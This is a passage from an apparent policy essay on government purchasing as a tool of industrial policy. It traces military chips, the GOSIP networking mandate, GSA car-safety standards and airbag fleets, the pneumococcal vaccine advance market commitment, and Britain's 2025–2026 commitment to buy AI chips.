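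Military buyers also required each supplier to arrange a second source, another American firm that could make an identical part, so that weapons would not be delayed if the first firm had production problems or left the business. To comply, companies had to share designs and manufacturing knowledge with rivals, which spread that knowledge through the industry. Slomovic adds that small firms welcomed the arrangement because an established second supplier reassured their customers.

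### After civilian customers took over

The military's influence on chip makers declined as its share of their sales fell. By 1979 defence and aerospace bought about 10 percent of the semiconductors that American firms sold on the open market, down from half in 1960. Military buyers wanted chips that tolerated heat and radiation, and they wanted the same model for the whole life of a weapon, long after civilian customers had switched to newer ones. Many chip makers no longer found these orders worth the trouble, and the chips in weapons fell behind those in commercial products.

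The Defense Department responded around 1980 with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits programme (VHSIC), which paid for the development of faster military chips and let its six main contractors choose their technology. The Pentagon preferred to give the contracts to defence electronics firms, on the theory that they would be more likely to put the chips into weapons, and encouraged them to team up with commercial chip makers.

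The VHSIC programme produced poor results for the money. Slomovic (1988) says that it had met its first technical goals, but that only one system, the F-111D aircraft, was receiving new circuit cards with the chips. Contractors blamed weapons managers for refusing to risk an expensive and untried part, a risk that the managers of Minuteman and Apollo had taken. Mowery judges that the programme failed to meet its objectives, even though it took ten years and nearly $900 million instead of the planned six years and just over $200 million. According to the Advisory Group on Electron Devices (1992), which advised the department, VHSIC also absorbed virtually all of the department's silicon research money during the 1980s.

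The department restricted commercial use of the results because it feared that the Soviet Union would copy them, and this reduced spillover. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices gave the possible restrictions as a reason for not taking part. Intel later developed the 80486, which had more than a million transistors, for commercial customers. Companies outside the programme were already making chips denser and faster, so it is hard to identify any change VHSIC made to the industry's direction.

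VHSIC was mainly a research programme, so its failure does not prove that purchases would have failed too. But the Defense Department could no longer offer large orders, and by the 1980s a commercial chip maker could earn more by assigning its best engineers to almost anything other than military work.

### OSI, TCP/IP and the rule on buying networks

Computers can exchange data only if they follow the same rules, called protocols. The internet uses a pair known as TCP/IP. The Internet Protocol (IP) gives each machine an address and specifies how to pass small packets of data from one network to the next. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) checks that the packets arrive complete and in order, and resends any that are missing. Researchers funded by the Defense Department developed both in the 1970s.

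Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) was a more ambitious alternative. International committees began work on it in the late 1970s. It divided communication into seven layers, from the electrical signal up to the application, with standards for each. It addressed a problem with the leading networks of the time, which belonged to single companies such as IBM and tied customers to their makers. *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) says that if OSI had worked, the internet as we know it would never have appeared.

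The Defense Department had adopted TCP/IP as a military standard while the National Bureau of Standards was promoting the rival OSI standards, and in 1983 the two agencies asked the National Research Council to compare the main protocols of each set. According to the History of Computer Communications, representatives of 19 government organisations began work in 1986 on a Government OSI Profile, or GOSIP, which would list the OSI standards that federal buyers should ask for. They hoped to simplify networks and make products from different makers work together. The government adopted the profile in February 1989 and made it compulsory for new networking products and major upgrades from August 1990, according to the *GOSIP Overview*.

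Manufacturers took OSI seriously. The Digital Equipment Corporation, a large computer maker, moved its network products to OSI in 1987, and Datapro's *GOSIP* (1991) describes workshops where suppliers agreed on how to implement the standards so that their products would be compatible. But OSI had to compete with TCP/IP, which already worked. The Defense Department's research network had switched to TCP/IP in 1983, and in the same year the University of California, Berkeley, included it in its version of Unix, an operating system that many universities used. Anyone who wanted to reach the people on those networks needed TCP/IP, and it became more useful as more people adopted it.

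The internet's protocols also improved faster than the rival OSI protocols. Developers wrote prototype code, tested it on a working network and revised it. The Internet Hall of Fame (2015), which honours the internet's builders and so represents the winning side, says that OSI's committees took years to adopt standards and that some were never fully implemented. It adds that the National Science Foundation and the Defense Department's research agency supported the internet throughout the 1980s. Federal research money was thus strengthening the internet's protocols while federal purchasing rules favoured OSI.

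The rule governed only what agencies bought, so an agency could pay for OSI software, leave it unused and run something else. *GOSIP & compliance* (Purvy, 2022), a post to an internet history mailing list, quotes a published account in which network administrators pointed this out and kept running TCP/IP. The supplier of unused software had a sale but no users to report faults or attract other customers, so the feedback that had improved Apollo's chips never began. In 1995 the government ended the mandate by revising the standard to let agencies buy TCP/IP instead.

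The Defense Department had a similar disappointment with programming languages. In the 1970s it was paying for software written in hundreds of them, which made programs expensive to maintain. It drew up detailed requirements for a common language, held a competition between four design teams and chose a winner in 1979, which it named Ada. During the 1980s it made Ada compulsory for a growing range of military software. Commercial programmers mostly chose C and later C++, so tools and trained people were easier to find for those languages, and many military projects asked for exemptions. The department dropped the mandate in 1997. Ada is still used in aircraft, railway signalling and other systems where a software fault can kill.

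### Whether officials can know which design will win

These cases lend support to critics of state direction, who say that officials cannot know which design will turn out best because that depends on future technical discoveries and on what millions of users will want. The armed services backed three designs for small electronics, but a fourth won. The standards bureau consulted widely and had the support of large manufacturers, but still made the mistake of backing OSI.

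A buyer can avoid much of this problem by specifying performance and leaving the design to suppliers. In the 1950s the armed services asked for lower weight and power use, few failures, and operation in heat and radiation. Texas Instruments could meet these needs with a device that no service had proposed. Levin attributes the government's flexibility to its being a major potential user that knew what it wanted the product to do. GOSIP, by contrast, listed particular protocols, so a supplier with a better network could not satisfy the rule by showing that the network worked.

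But performance specifications are not enough to ensure that government purchases influence an industry. VHSIC's contractors could choose their own technology, yet the programme had little visible effect on the industry because the armed forces were by then a small customer with unusual needs. Apollo specified a design, the three-input gate, and this worked well. The gate was the only chip then available in large quantities, so NASA's engineers were choosing a product they could test, whereas OSI's supporters were choosing standards that had been only partly implemented.

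The government's share of demand probably mattered more than the form of the specification. The government bought every chip sold in 1962. No comparable figure exists for network software in 1990, but Mowery reports that federal installations were already no more than 10 percent of American computers by 1966. Chip making also had many independent firms, but this did not weaken the government's influence while they all depended on it as a customer. Universities and companies could write TCP/IP software for one another without a federal purchase order, and the purchasing rule did not apply to them.

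The reply about performance is also weaker for networks, because two networks may each perform perfectly and still be unable to exchange a message, whereas two missile computers can use different circuits and both work. Networks need some common design, so a buyer cannot leave the design entirely to suppliers. The government could still have asked for a result, such as the ability of any new network to exchange mail and files with other agencies and with the universities they funded. Suppliers would then have had to show a working connection, and in 1990 TCP/IP was the easiest way to provide one.

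## Car safety: government purchases and regulation of the same product

Federal agencies buy very few of the cars sold in America. In 1982 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys supplies for other agencies, had a fleet of about 84,000 vehicles, while Americans bought roughly 8 million new cars that year. Replacing the whole fleet at once would have accounted for about 1 percent of sales. The history of military microchips suggests that such a small customer has little influence. Still, the government used its purchases to promote safer cars in the 1960s and 1980s, and both times it was also regulating the same cars or about to.

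### Standards for government cars

Carmakers in the 1950s generally blamed accidents on drivers. They believed that talk of safety hurt sales and that customers would not pay for safer designs, so they spent hardly anything on safety research, according to *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978). Kenneth Roberts, a congressman from Alabama, opened hearings on car safety in 1956. The most significant law to come out of them applied only to cars the government bought.

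Congress's *Public Law 88-515* (1964) barred federal agencies from buying passenger vehicles without the safety devices that GSA required, except vehicles for military field use. GSA had a year to publish its standards, and manufacturers then had a year and ninety days to meet them, so GSA's *Standard safety devices for automotive vehicles* (1965) took effect on 28 September 1966, in time for the 1967 models. GAO, the audit office of Congress, counted 17 standards in the first set. They covered padded instrument panels, stronger door latches, surfaces that reduced glare, and brakes with two separate hydraulic circuits, so that a leak in one would not leave the driver without brakes. One standard, GSA's *Exhaust emission control system for automotive vehicles* (1965), dealt with emissions rather than crashes.

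The most important item was probably the steering column. In older cars it was a rigid pole fixed to the front of the vehicle, and a head-on crash pushed it towards the driver's chest. GSA asked for a column that absorbed the impact. Manufacturers met this requirement with tubes that slid into one another and a part that crushed at a controlled force.

Manufacturers also put these features in cars they sold to the public. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, reports that no 1966 cars had the new steering column, but 63 percent of 1967 cars did, including every car that General Motors (GM), Chrysler and American Motors built in North America. Dual brakes went from 7 percent of 1965 cars to 54 percent of 1966 cars and all 1967 cars. The first general federal standards took effect only in January 1968, so they did not compel these changes.

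The purchasing rule was one of several pressures on the industry. Manufacturers had been developing safer steering columns for years, and dual brakes began to spread a year before GSA's standard applied. Ralph Nader's attack on GM's Corvair in *Unsafe at Any Speed* had made car safety a national issue, and carmakers could guess that a list for government cars would soon apply to all cars. Illinois required front seat belts from the 1961 model year, and about 30 other states had followed by 1966. GSA's list probably gave companies a deadline for changes they were already considering.

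The government also wanted more equipment on its cars while limiting what it would pay for them. Walberg (1968) reports testimony from a GSA official that the agency was short of bids because the law let it pay no more than $1,500 for a sedan. GSA was considering smaller cars, possibly including foreign ones.

### From the purchasing list to the 1966 act

President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in September 1966, after the Senate passed it 76 to 0. The act required the government to set safety standards for all new cars. Rothberg (1976), in *The U.S. Government's Automotive Safety Program*, quotes the congressional committee comparing these standards to a building code, which specifies how much weight a wall must carry but lets the builder choose the materials. Congress wanted such standards so that regulation would not stifle new designs.

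A new agency, later named the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had only months to write the first standards. It worked mainly from GSA's list and manufacturers' proposals. Bunch and Kubacki trace the origins of the 22 original passenger car standards and find that 16 came wholly or partly from GSA. The steering column standard, a rewrite of GSA's, limited the force on a dummy torso's chest to 2,500 pounds when the torso struck the steering assembly at 15 miles per hour.

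Borrowing the list made regulation easier for the industry to accept. Time reported in 1966 that carmakers supported the new law as long as the standards were "reasonable". Ford complained mainly that the first proposals left too little time to change production. Bunch and Kubacki, relying on the judgement of a retired official of the manufacturers' association, found that the industry approved of all the original standards except one on wheel nuts and discs. However, the companies had gone to court over the first version of another standard, on car interiors. The industry was less positive about later standards, many of which NHTSA devised itself.

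The early standards also appear to have worked. Kahane's figures imply that the new steering columns cut drivers' deaths in frontal crashes by about 12 percent. In 1976 GAO studied accidents in North Carolina and New York and found 15 to 25 percent fewer deaths and serious injuries in 1966 to 1968 models than in older cars. The reduction reached 25 to 30 percent for 1969 and 1970 models, with little further improvement in the next three years, perhaps because the easiest gains came first.

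Once the general standards included the requirements on its list, GSA stopped setting higher standards for the cars it bought. In *Roles of General Services Administration and Department of Transportation* (1970), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, recommended that GSA again require more than the law did. The NTSB wanted regulators to use GSA's experience with these cars when they wrote stricter rules for all vehicles. Government purchases would then test rules before they applied to all cars, as they had done unintentionally in the 1960s.

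### The fight over the airbag rule

An airbag protects people who are not wearing seat belts, and in the 1970s most Americans did not wear them. Surveys found that 19 percent of drivers wore belts in 1976 and 11 percent in 1979. When sensors detect a severe frontal crash, gas fills a nylon bag in about a twentieth of a second, before the driver can hit the steering wheel. Regulators called this passive protection because the occupant does not have to do anything. Belts that fastened themselves when the door closed also qualified.

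NHTSA announced in 1969 that it was considering such a requirement. In November 1970 the agency, then called the National Highway Safety Bureau (1970), said passive protection would be compulsory in the front seats of all cars built after 1 July 1973. No company yet sold cars with airbags. Rothberg describes the rule as an attempt to force the final development and adoption of an invention. Lawyers and economists call this approach technology-forcing, in which the regulator sets a requirement that products on the market cannot meet and expects the deadline to make companies invest.

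The deadline slipped repeatedly. Meanwhile, the government required 1974 models to have an interlock that stopped the engine from starting until the front belts were fastened. Drivers hated it, and Congress abolished the requirement that same year and ordered public hearings before any rule on passive protection. GM offered airbags as an option in 1974 and 1975, but the public bought only 10,281 cars with them, and no manufacturer offered airbags on 1976 to 1983 models.

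In 1976 the transportation secretary, William Coleman, held a hearing at which the Department of Transportation (1976) asked about costs, public acceptance and the proper role of government. He decided against requiring passive restraints, but his successor imposed a requirement in 1977. When GAO published *Passive Restraints for Automobile Occupants* (1979), all cars built after 1 September 1983 were due to have passive protection. GAO warned that an inflating airbag might injure someone sitting too close to it.

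The Reagan administration withdrew the rule in October 1981, before it took effect. Officials argued that most carmakers planned to comply with automatic belts that owners could detach, so the rule might save few lives. Insurance companies, which pay for injuries, sued to restore it. In June 1983 the Supreme Court decided *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* in their favour. All the justices agreed that the agency had acted arbitrarily, because it had not considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. The court sent the matter back for a decision with better reasons, but did not order the government to require airbags.

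In July 1984 Elizabeth Dole, by then the transportation secretary, issued a new rule that phased in automatic protection from September 1986 and covered all new cars by the 1990 model year. Carmakers could still comply by installing automatic belts, although the Department of Transportation acknowledged that it did not know how many people would use them. Dole also promised to drop the rule if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate seat belt laws, which gave carmakers a reason to campaign for such laws. Too few states met the conditions, so the rule survived. But by 1987, 29 states had belt laws in effect, and belt use had risen to 42 percent from 14 percent in 1984.

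### The government's 5,000 Tempos

While this dispute continued, GSA and NHTSA arranged to buy 5,000 Ford Tempos of the 1985 model year with driver airbags. Only Ford bid, and GM opposed the specification. According to GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984), NHTSA had the legal authority to run the project as research and to encourage other fleet owners to order similar cars.

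The Tempo was a small family car, while GM had put its 1970s airbags in large Buicks, Cadillacs and Oldsmobiles. Ford's paper *Supplemental Driver Airbag System* describes how engineers adapted parts from an experimental 1981 system to the smaller car. Ford then offered the car to commercial fleets. Insurers were among the early customers, and Travelers alone obtained almost 2,000 cars. The Defense Department bought 300 of the 1985 models. In 1987 GSA ordered 1,500 more Tempos for $12 million, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags* (1987).

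NHTSA also paid to add airbags to 539 state police cars. By July 1987 the police and government fleets had covered more than 200 million miles. *Occupant Injury Patterns in Crashes with Airbag Equipped Government Sponsored Cars* reports on 112 crashes in which an airbag inflated. In 103 the driver had minor injuries or none, and the worst injuries among the other nine were serious but not fatal. NHTSA later counted 167 such crashes and knew of no airbag that had failed to inflate as designed. Two airbags had inflated without a crash, but neither injured anyone.

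### How much the purchase contributed

Kahane's figures show how slowly airbags spread at first:

| Model year | New cars with any frontal airbag | New cars with a passenger airbag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1985 | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1986 | 0.5% | 0% |
| 1987 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 1988 | 1.2% | less than 0.1% |
| 1989 | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| 1990 | 25.7% | 1.4% |
| 1991 | 32.8% | 0.6% |
| 1992 | 51.2% | 4.5% |
| 1993 | 62.8% | 12.3% |
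| 1994 | 83.6% | 54.9% |
| 1995 | 99.5% | 88.8% |
| 1996 | almost 100% | 93.2% |
| 1997 | 100% | 100% |

Americans bought about 11 million new cars in 1985, so the first figure comes to about 12,000 cars. More than two-fifths of them were the government's Tempos, and most of the rest were presumably made by Mercedes, which had begun selling cars with airbags to the public. The government was therefore a major customer for airbags in 1985, although it bought only a small share of new cars.

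Consumer advocates who had pressed GSA to place the order later gave it much of the credit. In their account, the order gave Ford a lead, and competition then persuaded Chrysler to adopt airbags, which its chairman, Lee Iacocca, had attacked in his autobiography. Chrysler did change course in 1988. Automotive Fleet's *Chrysler Introduces Driver-Side Air Bags* (1988) reports that the company was making driver-side airbags standard in six of its car lines.

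Kahane, writing for NHTSA, mentions the Tempos only briefly and emphasises the 1984 rule and public preference. The table fits his account better. Four years after the government's order, only 3 percent of new cars had airbags. The share jumped to 26 percent in 1990, the first model year in which every car had to have automatic protection.

But automatic belts also satisfied the rule, so the rule does not explain why companies chose airbags. At first, more than 90 percent of complying cars used automatic belts. Drivers then began to show that they preferred airbags. NHTSA also made airbags more attractive to manufacturers by letting a company that installed a driver airbag keep an ordinary belt on the passenger side until the end of August 1993. Passenger airbags became common only in the 1994 models, after this exemption ended.

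The most plausible explanation is that the rule forced companies to change their cars, and customers then influenced which change they made. The government's purchase may have helped by showing that an airbag worked in an ordinary small car, but Mercedes was also selling airbags, and GM's cars of the 1970s had already provided some evidence. Insurers helped as early customers, but their lawsuit may have mattered more because it forced the government to reconsider the rule.

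In December 1991, Congress required airbags for the driver and front passenger in all new cars built from September 1997, and in light trucks a year later. When the law passed, about half of new cars already had a driver airbag, so it probably made more difference on the passenger side. All new cars had both airbags by the 1997 model year, one year ahead of the deadline.

### What a purchase and a rule can each do

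The government could order its Tempos without persuading the whole industry. GM's opposition did not matter once Ford had agreed to supply them, and no company could sue on the ground that the contract forced it to redesign its cars. The rule, by contrast, took from 1969 to 1984 to reach a form that lasted. A purchase also risks less political anger. An unpopular device in 5,000 government cars would have annoyed only some federal employees, while the interlock annoyed millions of people who had bought their own cars, and Congress removed it within a year.

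But GSA could not protect passengers in cars whose buyers preferred to spend the money on something else, such as a better radio. A rule covers those cars too, and manufacturers no longer have to fear that a rival will sell a cheaper car without the device. A rule can also work quickly. Only 12 percent of 1968 cars had head restraints, which reduce neck injuries, but the share rose to 88 percent in the 1969 model year, when they became compulsory. Bunch and Kubacki trace that requirement to a GSA standard as well.

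Trials in government fleets can also be misleading, because the people who use the fleets differ from the public. The Tempos and police cars had airbags only on the driver's side, and their drivers were adults, so these fleets provided no evidence of what a passenger airbag would do to a child. By January 2009 NHTSA had confirmed that airbags had killed 191 children in relatively low-speed crashes, 29 of them infants in rear-facing seats.

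The rule contributed to this danger because its crash test used adult dummies without seat belts, which favoured airbags that inflated with great force. In 1997 NHTSA allowed a gentler test, and manufacturers reduced the force. According to Kahane's summary of a later evaluation, child deaths from airbags in low- and moderate-speed crashes fell by 83 percent, with no loss of protection for belted drivers. If the government had first bought cars with passenger airbags for a trial with families as well as officials, it might have discovered the problem before the rule put these airbags in every new car.

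## A promise to buy vaccines that did not yet exist

When the American government bought microchips and airbags, at least one firm already knew how to make them. The best-documented promise to buy a product that no firm yet supplied was for a vaccine for children in poor countries. It is good evidence that such a promise can get factories built, but much weaker evidence that it can get new products invented.

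### Why firms neglected poor countries

Most rich countries adopted the hepatitis B vaccine for children decades before poor countries did, and research on diseases of poor countries, such as malaria, moved slowly. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, give several reasons. Poor countries have little money to spend. Vaccines also protect people who don't take them, by slowing the spread of disease, so people will pay less for a vaccine than it is worth to society. Buyers also press a company to lower its price once it has developed the vaccine.

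Economists call this last difficulty a hold-up problem. Suppose a dose costs $1 to make, and the factory space to make it costs another $1. The space is worth building for any dose the buyer values at more than $2. But once the factory exists, the company cannot recover what it spent by refusing to sell, so the two sides bargain only over the gain above the $1 production cost. If they split that gain equally, a dose worth $2.50 earns the company 75 cents towards factory space that cost $1. The company foresees this and builds only for doses worth at least $3.

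Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, give a general rule for how much capacity a company will build. Let *c* be the cost of producing a dose, *k* the cost of the capacity to make it, and *b* the fraction of the gain from a sale that the company can win in bargaining. Capacity should grow until the last dose is worth *c* + *k*, but the company stops sooner, when the last dose is worth *c* + *k*/*b*. The weaker its bargaining position, the less capacity it builds, and if research costs are also high, it may never develop the vaccine.

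An advance market commitment sets part of the payment for a product before a company invests in it. Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed the idea for vaccines in 2004. Donors put money into a fund that tops up the price of a vaccine meeting a specification, and in return the company agrees to keep selling it at a low price after the money runs out. Economists call this "pull" funding, as opposed to "push" funding such as research grants. Officials awarding a grant must choose a promising project before anyone knows whether it will work, whereas under a commitment they pay nothing if every project fails.

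### The pneumococcal programme, step by step

The first vaccine commitment concerned pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated in 2007 that it killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. A vaccine was already on sale, but it covered the strains common in rich countries. Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, launched the programme in 2009. It worked as follows:

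1. **The fund.** In 2007 the Gates Foundation and five countries (Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia and Norway) pledged $1.5 billion.
2. **The specification.** A vaccine had to cover at least 60 percent of the serious pneumococcal infections in the region where doctors would use it, and had to include three strains that were important in poor countries. The vaccine already on sale lacked two of them.
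3. **The price ceiling.** Companies competed for ten-year supply contracts under which they could charge at most $3.50 a dose.
4. **The share of the fund.** Gavi expected poor countries to need 200 million doses a year. A company that committed itself to supplying a given fraction of that amount secured the same fraction of the fund, so each million doses of annual supply was worth $7.5 million.
5. **The top-up.** The fund paid the company an extra $3.50 for each early dose, which made $7 in all, until the company had used up its share.
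6. **The orders.** The programme was open to 73 countries. A country had to order the vaccine, contribute about 20 cents a dose, and already be giving 70 percent of its children the standard vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Gavi paid the rest of the ordinary price from its other funds, so the $1.5 billion covered only the top-ups.

In the first round in 2010, the drug companies GSK and Pfizer each committed to supplying 30 million doses a year. That was 15 percent of the expected need, so each secured $225 million of the fund. The table shows what either company would have earned from this contract if it had delivered the full amount from the first year and countries had ordered every dose at the ceiling price.

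| Contract year | Doses | Ordinary price | Top-up | Total revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 million | $105 million | $105 million | $210 million |
| 2 | 30 million | $105 million | $105 million | $210 million |
| 3 | 30 million | $105 million | $15 million | $120 million |
| 4 to 10 | 210 million | $735 million | none | $735 million |
| Total | 300 million | $1,050 million | $225 million | $1,275 million |

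The company would receive an average of $4.25 a dose, including 75 cents from the fund. It would have all its money from the fund by early in the third year, soon after paying for its factory.

The rule for dividing the fund came from economists who advised the programme, including Kremer, Levin and Snyder. An earlier plan would have paid the top-up on each dose without requiring a supply commitment. According to their model, a company with no competitors would then gain nothing from building a larger factory, because it could eventually collect the whole fund with a small one. A larger factory would only let it collect the money sooner, and the company would lose nothing by waiting if the unspent money earned interest for it.

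### What the programme achieved

GSK and Pfizer enlarged their commitments in later rounds. By 2016, 60 of the 73 countries had introduced the vaccine and Gavi was distributing more than 160 million doses a year, enough for over 50 million children at three doses each. By 2018 nearly half of the young children in these countries were receiving the full course, a higher share than in the rest of the world. India, the most populous of the countries, did not start until 2017, at first in just five states. A third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, qualified in 2019 with a vaccine expected to sell for $2 a dose.

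Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine has reached more than 150 million children and saved 700,000 lives. It is harder to say how much of this benefit to credit to the commitment, because companies might have supplied some of these countries anyway. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows when or at what price that would have happened.

They try to address this by comparing the pneumococcal vaccine with one against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi bought the rotavirus vaccine over roughly the same period but without an advance commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine, and shortages were less severe. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it, and more than 12 million years of healthy life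 would have been lost.

The comparison makes it plausible that the commitment sped things up, but it covers only two vaccines, which differed in more than their funding. The authors also helped design the programme they were judging. *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of outside reviews of their paper, calls robustness checks on the estimates an obvious next step.

### Whether the donors paid too much for too little

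The new vaccines were already in late-stage clinical trials when the donors made their pledge. GSK and Pfizer had developed them with rich countries in mind, where a dose sells for far more; the American government was paying $137 in 2019. Critics therefore object that the donors rewarded two large companies for research they had already done. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, campaigned for a price of $5 for all three doses, less than half the $10.50 they cost under the price ceiling. Critics could also point out that competition, which should have lowered the price, took about a decade to arrive.

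Kremer and colleagues reply that the programme's main task was to increase manufacturing capacity. A company with a finished vaccine and a factory large enough for Europe and America has little reason to build another for customers who pay a fraction of the price. Kremer and Glennerster had proposed commitments for vaccines that were far from ready, such as a malaria vaccine. The donors may have preferred a quick success, and politicians rarely put much effort into projects whose benefits will come after they leave office. Companies with a nearly finished product also have more reason to lobby for a commitment than researchers with an early idea.

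The economists argue that the relevant price is the lowest one a company would accept, which may be well above its manufacturing cost. The company may have to pay for new factory space, and it may fear that richer countries will demand the same discount. Since the vaccine saves lives cheaply, donors lose much more if a company refuses than if they overpay somewhat. Kremer and colleagues calculate how likely a refusal would have to be for the $3.50 ceiling to be a better choice than one of $2. If donors could use the savings to gain a year of healthy life for $1,638 through other health programmes, a 1.5 percent risk of refusal is enough to justify the higher price, but the risk would have to exceed 25 percent if they could do so for $150.

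This reply supports paying a generous price under uncertainty, but it does not show that $3.50 was necessary. GSK and Pfizer were both still taking part after the price fell to $2.90, and the authors concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less from the start.

Their answer about the third supplier is weaker. Gavi held part of the fund back for later rounds, and $262 million was still available when the Serum Institute qualified. This may have encouraged the company to enter, but it had also received substantial push funding, so its entry cannot be credited to the commitment alone. Holding money back also has a drawback when no vaccine exists yet, because the first company to succeed can expect a smaller reward.

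The commitment probably changed which children received a vaccine and how soon, and those children benefited greatly. But GSK and Pfizer had already decided to develop their vaccines, so the case is poor evidence that a promise to buy can steer firms toward a problem they would otherwise ignore.

### Evidence that expected demand moves research

Better evidence on research comes from policies that enlarged the market for medicines but had other aims. In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), the economist Amy Finkelstein studied three American policies. In the late 1980s the federal government set up a fund to compensate people injured by certain childhood vaccines, and this protected manufacturers from lawsuits. In 1991 it recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants. In 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began to cover flu vaccines.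 Each policy raised the profit a company could expect from vaccines against particular diseases but not from vaccines against others.

Finkelstein compared the number of clinical trials of new vaccines in the two groups before and after the policies. Trials for the affected diseases rose about two and a half times relative to the others. She estimated that each additional dollar of expected yearly revenue led companies to spend about six cents more a year on research. She found no clear increase in earlier laboratory research, which suggests that companies mostly developed existing candidates further. For flu, the resulting innovation may have been worth more than the extra vaccinations. For some other diseases, companies mainly developed rival products that took sales from vaccines already in use.

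In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn studied how market size affects the development of new drugs in general. A good new drug creates its own market, so they used a change in market size that drug companies did not cause, the aging of the American population. As the large generation born after the Second World War grew older, the number of potential customers rose for drugs that middle-aged people take and fell for drugs that young people take. Across more than thirty categories of drug between 1970 and 2000, a 1 percent increase in the potential market led to about 4 percent more new drugs, not counting generics.

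That figure is surprisingly large. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2015), a later paper by Pierre Dubois and colleagues, used sales from several countries and estimated a much smaller increase of about 0.23 percent. By their estimate, one more new drug requires an average of $2.5 billion in additional revenue, which is more than the entire pneumococcal fund. The studies show that companies direct research towards expected sales, but their estimates of the amount differ so much that a government could easily offer far too little.

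Drug companies could also be fairly sure that Medicare would keep paying for flu vaccines and that the population would continue to age. They need the same confidence in a special fund, so its money must be legally committed in a way that prevents a later government from spending it on something else.

### Britain's promise to buy AI chips

In November 2025 the British government announced an advance market commitment for AI hardware. *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal* (Narayan, 2025), a letter from the minister for AI to a parliamentary committee, sets out the terms. The government would act as "first customer" for British start-ups, spending up to £100 million on their chips for public supercomputers once the companies had reached a high-performance benchmark, subject to due diligence. The letter does not specify the benchmark.

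The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (June 2026) raised the sum to £150 million and restricted it to new kinds of chip for inference, which means running a trained model. The plan argues that many hardware start-ups cannot get beyond a prototype without a credible first customer, because private buyers want to see a chip working in a real system. The plan did not require the chips to come from British companies, as the business publication Raconteur pointed out.

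The government had intended to award the money in the summer. In December 2026 it announced contracts worth £146.8 million with three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026). Lumai's processors compute with light, which may use much less energy than conventional chips. The hardware will go into a £750 million supercomputer that researchers, small firms and public bodies can use for free. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expects the first part to start running in early 2028, according to its *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice seeking a site for the machine.

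It is therefore too early to say whether the chips will work well or whether private customers will follow. The final arrangement looks more like an ordinary early purchase than the vaccine programme did. Any company whose vaccine met the specification could compete for the pneumococcal fund, whereas the British government has already chosen its three suppliers. EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026) notes that the announcement did not say how the money would be divided between the companies or give a delivery timetable, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much of the risk of failure each company bears. The state's investment fund also holds stakes in OLIX and Fractile, which gives the government a reason to be lenient if one of their chips falls short.

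The sum is tiny beside the world market for AI chips, and modest even by the companies' standards. Fractile alone raised £165 million in a single round in May 2026. The government can, however, offer a working installation that other customers can inspect, much as the 5,000 Tempos let fleet owners see an airbag in an ordinary car. If the purchase succeeds, it may move some investment towards more efficient chips and towards Britain. It will have little influence on what people use AI for, since the same chip can run a medical model or an advertising model.

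### What a buyer must be able to specify

A binding promise needs a description, written before the product exists, that distinguishes useful products from useless ones. If the description is vague, companies will fear that the buyer will reject their work or threaten to reject it to force down the price, and the hold-up problem returns. If the description is precise but badly chosen, a company can meet it in full and still supply something that nobody wants.

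The small contribution from each country in the vaccine programme, which Kremer and colleagues call a "kill switch", was partly a safeguard against this. They explain that donors cannot simply reserve the right to refuse a useless product, because if the fund can be spent only on the promised vaccine, the donor and the company can both gain by approving a bad one and sharing the money this releases. A country that has to pay even a few cents a dose has no reason to order a vaccine that doesn't work. The safeguard matters most when the product is many years away, because the need may change. Kremer and colleagues give the example of a good malaria vaccine that arrives after genetic engineers have wiped out the mosquitoes that carry the disease.

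Chips are fairly easy to specify because an engineer can measure how many answers a machine produces per second and how much electricity it uses. But the models that researchers want to run in 2028 may differ from those the companies planned for in 2026, and a chip that suits one design may run another badly.

"Socially useful AI" is much harder to specify than a vaccine. Almost everyone agreed that fewer children should die of pneumonia, and doctors could test whether a vaccine protected them. People do not similarly agree on what software for schools should achieve. A government could pay for higher exam results, but then companies would build software that drills pupils for exams, even if parents and teachers cared more about curiosity or giving teachers time for struggling children.

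Even if everyone agreed on the goal, it would be hard to judge whether a product had met it. Suppose a health service promises to pay for software that reduces emergency admissions among people over 75. The software may correctly identify a patient who is getting worse, but the patient will still end up in hospital if no nurse is free to visit, so the same product could succeed in one town and fail in another. Admissions also rise and fall with the weather and with flu, so the health service would need a trial in which some doctors used the software and others did not. The developer might then update the software, and the trial would have tested a version no longer in use.

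Rapid progress in AI adds a risk that vaccine donors hardly faced. A target that looks difficult when officials write it may become easy a year later because of a new general-purpose model. The fund would then reward a company for a few weeks of work on a product that would have appeared anyway. This is a more extreme form of the complaint about the pneumococcal vaccine. If officials kept the right to raise the target, companies could no longer rely on the promise.

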